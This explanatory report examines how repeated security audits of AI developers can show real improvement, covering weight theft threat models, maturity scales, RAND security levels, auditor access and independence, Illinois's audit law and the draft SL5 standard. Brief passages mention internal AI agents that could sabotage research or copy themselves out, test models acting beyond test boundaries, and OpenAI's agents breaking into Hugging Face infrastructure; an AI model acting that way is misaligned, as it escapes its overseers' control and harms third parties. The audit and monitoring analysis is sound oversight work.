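# Measuring whether AI developers' security practices improve between repeated audits

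## What a repeated security audit measures

In a security audit of an AI developer, qualified outsiders examine how well the company protects its models, code, data and internal systems from theft and tampering. A repeated audit is the same examination done again later, with the two results compared to find out whether the company's security has improved. Defence departments and software contractors have used such assessments for decades, but AI developers have barely started, so much of the evidence on whether the method works comes from defence and software.

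### What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled them out because they embody nearly everything expensive about building a model, from the computing power to the training data, and a thief gets them without paying for any of it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Weights run to terabytes, so defenders can notice or block a bulk transfer more easily than the leak of an idea.

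Training code and the methods behind it are harder to guard because they sit in documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also lists a model's inputs and outputs as critical assets, since an attacker can poison the inputs and use the outputs to train an imitation of the model.

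Credentials (passwords, keys, contractors' accounts) matter because of what they give access to. According to a 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a third-party contractor's access.

An audit should treat AI agents working inside the company both as assets to protect and as possible sources of attack. These agents often have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and one with access to training systems could try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a form of insider threat, though the first draft of their standard contains no measures specific to it. Test environments also need to contain the model being tested as well as keep intruders out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified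 incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, from hobbyists to the most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations. It also counted 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from mundane ones, such as exploiting outdated software, to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

### One control, followed through

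A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that someone can check. For example, two-person approval for copying model weights prevents any employee from moving the weights to another machine until a second authorised person agrees. This is meant to ensure that one stolen password or one bribed engineer is not enough to copy the weights. RAND lists multiparty authorisation among its measures for sensitive access to weights, and Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorisation of critical operations on the models that most need protection.

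A company can have this control to different degrees. A maturity level is a step on an ordered scale of how established a practice is. The table below applies a typical five-step scale to two-person approval, with a zero for a control that does not exist. The entries are invented for illustration.

| Maturity level | What an assessor would find |
|---|---|
| 0, not done | Any engineer with access can copy the weights alone. |
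| 1, improvised | Engineers usually ask a colleague first, but nothing stops one who doesn't. |
| 2, repeatable | One team has a written routine and mostly follows it. Other teams with access have none. |
| 3, defined | A single policy covers the whole company, and software refuses a copy until a second person approves. |
| 4, measured | The company counts requests, refusals, emergency overrides and approvals granted within seconds, and sets a limit for the last two. |
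| 5, measured and improved | The company changes the control on the strength of those counts, for instance by closing an override route that people used too freely. |

Who assigns the level matters as much as the scale. In a self-assessment, the developer rates itself, usually by filling in a questionnaire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment covers either or both, and an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through evidence to give others assurance. The audits the paper recommends for leading AI companies also require independence from the company and deep access to non-public information.

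The argument for independent audits is that a developer under pressure to ship has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its own precautions are sufficient. But insiders know more, and an outsider without access may miss problems even if they have no conflict of interest.

In the example, the developer's security team might rate itself at level 3 because the policy exists and the software is in place. An auditor would ask for the copying logs and then try to copy a harmless test file of the same kind from a single account. If the attempt succeeds through an old administrator account that the software does not cover, the auditor records a finding, which is a weakness the developer is expected to fix. One complete assessment is called a round, and the first round is the baseline. Every later comparison depends on the scoring standard, which is the list of controls and the rules for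 rating them.

### Two kinds of scale

Maturity scales come from software procurement. In the 1980s, after several US military projects that relied on software subcontractors ran over budget and finished far behind schedule, the Air Force funded a study at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Watts Humphrey, who joined the institute from IBM in 1986, built on an earlier grid for quality management to develop what became the Capability Maturity Model. It ranked a contractor's processes on five levels, from improvised to continually optimised, and assessors used a questionnaire and an evaluation method to decide each firm's level. Many fields have since borrowed the idea. The US Department of Defense, for example, applies a descendant of the model, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, to its contractors.

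The model is based on the belief that organisations with more mature processes produce more predictable results. The institute itself described the supporting evidence as less than rigorous, and critics noted that plenty of software succeeded without mature processes. A further problem for security is that a maturity level describes only how reliably a company carries out a practice, and even a practice carried out very reliably may not stop the attacker in question.

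RAND first defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of attacker that a system could probably withstand, and then worked out what measures each level would require. Its team interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, scored how feasible each of the 38 attack routes was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if criminal syndicates can carry out an attack but opportunistic professionals can't, the defence against it starts at SL3. The experts then used their judgement to adjust the placements. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

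| Level | Attacker that the system can probably withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights on servers only, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Multiparty authorisation, two independent security layers |
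| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage network, eight independent layers |

RAND called these lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an attempt to make it available by 2028 or 2029.

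A company can score high on the maturity scale and low on RAND's. For example, a developer might run all the SL1 and SL2 controls very well, measuring how fast it installs updates, training its staff to spot fraudulent emails and revising both programmes every quarter. It would earn a 5 for maturity on those controls. But the SL2 threat model excludes insiders, so one disgruntled employee with access to the weights may be able to steal them. Improving the same controls further would not raise the company above SL2.

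Averaging makes the mismatch between audit scores and actual security worse. Suppose an auditor rates ten controls, and nine of them rise from level 4 to level 5 between two rounds. The tenth, keeping track of every copy of the weights, stays at 1 because a forgotten copy sits on a poorly guarded research server. The average rises from 3.7 to 4.6, but an attacker could steal the forgotten copy in either year. RAND makes the general point that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for a gap in another, which is a reason to distrust any single averaged score.

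The reverse is also possible. A small laboratory might keep its weights on an isolated machine in a guarded room, with no written procedure and only the habits of three careful people to rely on. That could hold off a strong attacker for a while, but it would fairly rate at level 1 for maturity because the protection might not last if one of the three left.

The two scales overlap. RAND's benchmarks for SL1 to SL4 require successive steps of a maturity model for network access that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes, so some maturity is necessary for a higher security level, though not sufficient. The security level also depends on attackers' abilities, which change over time. RAND's feasibility scores describe attackers as they were in 2024, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a working exploit at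 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. A developer that changes nothing can therefore keep its maturity level but withstand fewer attackers than before.

### Why a second score can differ from the first

If two-person approval scores 2 in the first round and 4 in the second, any of five things could have caused the rise.

- The control changed. Software now blocks copies that only one person has requested, in every team, and the company tracks the exceptions.
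- The evidence changed. The software was already there in the first round, but nobody could produce the logs. Or the company has since written a much better policy document and does exactly what it did before.
- The scope changed. The first round took in a research cluster where people ignored the rule, and the second left it out.
- The assessor changed, and the new one reads "measured" more generously.
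- The scoring standard changed. Level 4 used to require a count of emergency overrides and no longer does.

Only the first of these is an improvement in security. Better evidence is somewhat useful because it tells outsiders more, but an attacker faces the same obstacles as before. A falling score is just as ambiguous, because a stricter auditor can give a lower score to a company whose controls have improved.

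The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how several of these changes can occur together even when the assessor tries to keep the method consistent. The index gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two. One new reviewer joined the panel, and reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute also revised its questions to companies about their ties to outside evaluators. xAI fell from a D to an F and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. Its lower grade may reflect worse practices, thinner evidence, or both, and the grade alone can't show which. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.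 It also publishes what it changed between editions, and readers need that record to judge whether a changed grade reflects changed practices.

### What exists so far

A search through early December 2026 found no published series of independently verified security scores for any AI developer. The *AI Safety Index* comes closest, but it does not measure security in the sense used here. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. The Institute also says it cannot independently verify companies' claims. These limitations are common. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

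*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but this is a commentator's one-off estimate, not the result of an inspection. The same essay notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one control from RAND's SL4 list, a rule that only approved programs may run. The report also describes a limit on outgoing data, which the company enforces in the network, although SL4 calls for hardware. A company's controls may therefore straddle two levels, which a single figure for its security hides. The information about these controls comes from Anthropic itself.

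Outsiders are getting more access to AI companies, but so far mostly to study the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. They will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and how models are monitored, but their reports are not out yet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed an accord with the US administration, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor "model safety". The companies also promised internal controls to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, which comes close to security, but none of the milestones CNA lists mentions protecting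 model weights.

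## Appointing the auditor and setting access and timing

Before an audit begins, someone must decide who the auditor will be, what they may see and when they will return. These decisions limit what a second audit can show. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, a rising score may reflect the auditor's wish to keep the client. If the auditor read only documents in the first audit and gets system logs in the second, the new findings may be weaknesses that were already there the first time. If three years pass between audits, the company may have replaced so many systems that few of the original controls are left to compare.

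### What the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels apply to the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
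|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of several versions of a model from outside, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | One system shows no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | Practice does or doesn't match policy in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
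| AAL-3, high | Several years. Authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, short-notice inspections, checks on hardware | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to deceive the auditors | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of yet | Possibly late 2027 |

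The dates for levels above AAL-1 all assume new investment. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

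AAL-1 is too weak to measure whether security has improved. The technical work is mostly testing how a model behaves, and the auditor largely relies on the company's own account of its internal practices. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors could catch basic failures of security controls, but only in the areas they sample. At AAL-3, auditors would directly verify every material part of the company's information security.

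Changing the AAL between rounds can produce a false trend. Suppose an AAL-1 auditor reads the policy on two-person approval for copying weights, interviews the head of security and rates the control at maturity level 3. A year later, an AAL-2 auditor samples the logs, finds that one team has never followed the policy, and rates the control at 2. The score has fallen although the company's practices haven't changed. The simplest remedy is to keep access the same. If access has to grow, the auditor can rate the second round twice, once using only the kinds of evidence available in the first round and once using all the evidence. The auditor then compares the restricted rating with the baseline and uses the full rating as the baseline for later rounds.

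Companies may also refuse access to something they showed the year before. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. In a repeated audit, this would at least stop a company from keeping last year's good rating by refusing access.

The choice of systems to audit matters as much as the depth of access. A company may defend its public product well but leave its weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch. An auditor who examined only the product could accurately report improvements every year but miss the systems from which a thief would steal the weights.

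Access also creates a risk, because an attacker may find the auditor easier to break into than the developer. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards, reported two security incidents of its own in 2026 on its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed the organisation's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, but they may then be able to keep less evidence for the next audit.

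### What the law requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A second round is therefore unlikely before 2029.

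The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text (a version prepared before final passage), covers information security only in part. It requires each developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it doesn't list specific security controls. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls in detail. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but not to experts in information security.

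The text's independence rules bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provisions do not require auditor rotation or expressly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services.

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents, or require the auditor to read them on site. These restrictions are sensible, but they complicate a second audit. If the first auditor could not keep the evidence, a new auditor may be unable to check why a control received its rating.

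The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report has to explain the audit's methodology, list conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. These records are useful to a later auditor, but they don't make two rounds comparable. "Substantially complied" doesn't indicate a level of security, so a company could receive that verdict every year while its security improved, stagnated or slowly declined. Developers also write the frameworks they are judged against, so a developer that weakened a promise could find it easier to comply the following year. It would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which would at least alert readers that the standard had changed.

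Developers may be able to comply through a federal law instead if Illinois designates one as equivalent to its own. That law would have to require independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, but the condition does not include audits of weight security. A developer that switched to the federal law could end its series of Illinois audits after one or two rounds.

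The penalties may also be too small to matter to the largest companies. Levi and colleagues give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, including not having the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. The first penalty could therefore cost a company no more than an AAL-2 audit.

California and New York require developers to assess risks and publish documents about them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this self-reporting with the independent verification that Illinois requires, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an equivalent audit. Both states' laws cover information security, according to Brundage and colleagues. Readers can compare a company's documents from one year to the next, but the documents are the company's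 own account of its practices.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes independent external security reviews among its security measures. Each signatory sets its own security goal, and the Code has no common scale for scoring progress towards it. Two reviews of one company could be comparable if the company kept the same goal, scope and method, but the Code does not guarantee that it will.

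### Voluntary audits

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for each of its six signatory companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The controls chiefly concern the models' behaviour, so a company could satisfy the accord without having its auditor test how well its model weights are protected.

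Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies, or one company in two successive years, could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord is only one page long, so the omissions are easy to confirm.

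Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October 2026 it announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds access similar to an employee's.

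METR is in the highest tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. This access looks deeper in some respects than AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues define it, but it falls short of AAL-3, where auditors may examine any system.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is working on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Reuters does not give Faculty's tier. Neither assignment is an audit of information security.

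In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Repeating the Anthropic exercise with the same scope and effort could show whether the company had fixed those vulnerabilities and whether new ones were harder to find. METR's list of publications up to early November includes no such repeat.

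METR, however, has reviewed the same section of Anthropic's risk report twice, in May and November 2026, a rare case of one outside reviewer returning to the same subject at the same AI company. The section covers the risks of automated research, and METR assessed the company's argument rather than testing a list of controls, so the reviews don't provide a security score. They do show that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

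An audit team's size also limits what it can review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, which collected reactions from security companies, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some areas unreviewed. If those areas differ from year to year, the number of findings may fall just because the team looked elsewhere.

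### Who controls the published report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

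According to those people, the companies were worried about trade secrets and about evaluators carrying information to rivals. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets but also give each company a different auditor, making scores harder to compare between companies.

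Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve full reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

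Critics see a problem even when a contract promises independence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The investigation of the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI platform Hugging Face, supports both sides to some extent. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

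Security audit reports should redact details that would help an attacker, such as the name of a poorly guarded server, and outsiders can judge whether security has improved without them. To do so, they need to know which parts of the company the auditor examined, how many controls passed in each round, how many old findings the auditor retested, and whether the company removed anything that would change the conclusion. Anthropic's agreement with METR helps with the question of removals by letting the evaluators challenge a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

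### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that is banned from taking payment for favourable results still faces financial pressure, because it may expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, separate audits from consulting and avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields often set the threshold for heavy dependence at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI may struggle to stay below that threshold because it has so few potential clients.

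Many AI experts also have conflicts of interest because they hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would allow recent employees to do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

The most direct evidence that hiring arrangements matter comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants, in which 233 were assigned to a new system and the rest stayed under the existing one.

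The new system randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then remeasured a random sample of the same pollution sources. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was above it. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants they audited cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations.

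So the plants with honest auditors had higher reported pollution than the others, even though they emitted less. Similarly, if a regulator began choosing AI companies' security auditors between two rounds, scores might fall just as the companies began to fix problems that earlier auditors had overlooked. If the auditor were equally lenient in both rounds, scores could stay flat even if the security controls had changed.

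The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus. Measuring a chimney again is also easier than repeating an assessment of how a company protects its model weights. Still, a regulator could copy most of the design by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and having a second team retest a few controls. Illinois can already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering its law. A similar fee could pay for auditors, although the Act doesn't provide for that.

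METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it use their models for free. In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. This outside funding means METR does not need Anthropic's money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for access.

### Keeping or changing the auditor

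Keeping the same auditor makes two rounds easier to compare, because the auditor already knows the systems, remembers which evidence supported each rating and is more likely to interpret the scale the same way. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to stay for several years. But familiarity can make an auditor less suspicious, and an auditor who missed a weakness in the first round has a reason not to look hard for it in the second.

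A new auditor has no earlier judgement to defend and may notice what the old one took for granted. However, the new auditor also interprets the scale differently, so a change in score may partly reflect that difference rather than a real change in security. Changing auditors also means that another team has to learn the company's systems and more outsiders get access to them.

Financial regulators have settled on compromises. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets a US-listed company keep its audit firm but requires a new lead partner after five years. European Union law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. Either approach could work for AI developers if the handover is planned so that ratings from before and after it can be compared. The outgoing and incoming auditors could rate the same sample of controls in the same weeks without seeing each other's ratings.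 If the incoming auditor's ratings were half a level lower on average, a fall of about that size in the next audit might reflect the change of auditor rather than a real decline in security.

### How often to return

Yearly audits find lapses sooner than three-yearly ones. If a control is equally likely to fail at any time between audits, and only the next audit reveals the failure, it will go unnoticed for six months on average with yearly audits and eighteen months with three-yearly ones. Over six years, yearly audits also produce seven rounds of results, including the baseline. Three-yearly audits produce only three, so one unusual round could be mistaken for a trend.

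Waiting longer between audits would save money and give slow improvements time to show. At the AAL-2 price, three yearly audits would cost at least $3 million, compared with $1 million for one. The companies covered by Illinois's rules can afford that, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. But a project such as moving weights to an isolated storage network may take years, and a yearly score could stay flat until it is finished. Yearly visits can also encourage companies to tidy up just before each one, especially if they know the date. The US scheme for defence contractors combines assessments every three years with annual declarations by the contractor, but AI developers change their systems so often that a declaration seems a poor substitute for a visit.

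Brundage and colleagues recommend matching reviews to how quickly things change. They suggest deep assessments of governance and overall security once or twice a year, further reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An audit's conclusion should also expire when the conditions it relied on no longer hold.

For two-person approval, this could mean a full test every year, an extra check whenever the company opens a new data centre, and software that continuously counts copies of the weights made without a second approval. Comparisons over time should use the yearly tests. Extra checks happen when something has changed or gone wrong, so adding their findings to the yearly score would penalise a company for being examined more often. The continuous counts can show whether the control worked all year and,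 if it failed, on which day.

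## Choosing the controls and keeping the scale comparable

Readers can compare two yearly tests of a company only if both teams looked for the same controls on the same systems and rated them by the same rules. This is hard because AI developers replace their systems quickly and the people who maintain a scoring standard keep improving it. One public index of AI companies replaced more than half of its questions between two editions. Security standards will change too, so their writers should decide in advance how to measure progress when they do.

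### Writing a standard for more than one round

The assessor first needs a list of the systems in scope. For model weights, the list should include every place that holds a copy, such as backups, research servers and rented cloud machines, and every system that controls access to those places, such as the company's login service. In the second round, the assessor can ask what happened to any server that is no longer on the list.

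The next step is to write the controls as statements that an assessor can find true or false. "The company appropriately restricts access to model weights" is too vague, because two competent assessors could disagree about what is appropriate. A better statement for two-person approval would be: "On every listed system that holds weights, software refuses to copy them until a second authorised person approves." An assessor can disprove that by making one copy without that approval. A requirement to review approvals every month belongs in a separate statement, because a company might meet one requirement and not the other.

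Loosely worded indicators have caused problems for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) noted that developers had misinterpreted some indicators, and it suggested splitting them into narrower ones. One early indicator gave a point for a clear description of several capabilities, however broad. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with an indicator for disclosing which capabilities the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

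The standard also has to say what evidence each rating needs. For two-person approval, the rules might look like this:

| Maturity level | Evidence the assessor needs before giving it |
|---|---|
| 1, improvised | Interviews in which staff describe the practice |
| 2, repeatable | One team's written routine and a sample of its approvals |
| 3, defined | The company-wide policy, the software settings from every listed system, and a failed attempt to copy a test file from a single account |
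| 4, measured | All of that, plus twelve months of counts of requests, refusals and overrides |
| 5, measured and improved | All of that, plus dated changes to the control that the company made because of those counts |

The standard also needs rules for awkward cases. If software enforces two-person approval on nine systems out of ten, the standard could give the whole control the rating of its worst system or rate each system separately. Either works if both audits use the same method. If the company can't produce a log, the assessor should record "not shown" rather than "absent". Otherwise, a log that turns up a year later will look like a new control.

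Finally, the assessor gives the standard a version number and a date, and nobody edits it until the round is over. Questions will still come up during the visit, such as whether an AI agent can count as the second person. The assessor should write down each ruling and give the list to the next team, who otherwise couldn't tell from the text that the standard had changed.

### The SL5 Standard

The main AI-specific candidate for such a standard is the SL5 Standard, the draft for RAND's highest security level. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay (a set of additions) to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls for each organisation to fill in. For instance, the control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation chooses which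 commands. The SL5 Standard reprints NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI developers. Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten groups and includes a chapter on buildings.

The design keeps the weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, each housed in a single building and inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected thief would need too long to copy the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Anyone who enters the secure areas unescorted needs the highest of five vetting levels, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The developer must also hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it for hidden attacks on its models.

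Version 0.1 includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting security features designed into chips. The aim is to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. A developer could construct the right buildings and buy the right chips but leave its weights where the new controls don't protect them, so an assessor should rate separately whether a control is ready and whether it is in use.

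Nobody could score a developer against version 0.1 as it stands. The draft has no rating levels and doesn't explain how to test each control. NIST publishes assessment procedures for its own catalogue in a companion document, SP 800-53A, but somebody would have to write new ones for the SL5 additions. Some would be much easier to write than others:

| Requirement in the draft | Could two assessors reach the same answer? |
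|---|---|
| At least two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites | Yes. They can count the devices and check who made them. |
| Interlocking double doors at every entrance to a secure area | Yes. They can visit each entrance. |
| Two people approve sensitive operations | Only after fixing the list of operations, which the developer writes. |
| A limit on outgoing data that makes stealing the weights infeasible | Only after fixing the size of the weights and the number of days that counts as infeasible. |
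| Screening of outside data for attacks on AI models | Probably not. The developer sets the detection thresholds, and the draft concedes that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. |

The draft comes closest to describing a test procedure when it deals with AI chips. Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of the chips to confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory, that the chips can prove their identity, and that they reject unsigned firmware (the low-level software that runs a device). A second assessor could repeat those tests and expect the same results.

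Much else depends on the developer's choices. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, so raising that threshold would reduce the number of models the next audit covers. NIST's text calls for regular tests of whether data can leak out, but the draft doesn't set a frequency. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer to NIST's separate guidance on supply chains. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

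The standard will also change substantially. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, and will contain many more controls. Some of the existing values are provisional. Version 0.1 requires racks that reduce electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, but its appendix leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough. If a later version lowers the figure, a developer whose racks fail today could pass without changing them.

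A version number may not identify the exact text. A web copy of the draft from Thiergart and colleagues carries the note "updated June 4, 2026" but is still version 0.1. An auditor who used the draft for a baseline should keep the text they used and the documents it depends on. For example, a separate framework details the five vetting levels, and NIST revised SP 800-53 in August 2025.

Competing standards are also in development. NIST published a concept paper for its own AI overlays in August 2025 and asked for comments on an outline by February 2026. According to the AI safety research programme MATS, the SL5 team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. These mock data centres would be a good place to test whether two assessors can agree on a rating.

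### Prescriptive and outcome-based requirements

The SL5 draft mixes prescriptive requirements with outcome-based ones. A prescriptive requirement specifies what the developer must install, such as two encryption devices from different suppliers. An outcome-based requirement specifies a result, such as making theft of the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales", and lets the developer choose the method.

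Prescriptive requirements make change easier to measure, because a second assessor can count the same devices. But the requirements go out of date, and they can penalise a company for replacing a required device with something better. A company can also keep passing while its protection weakens.

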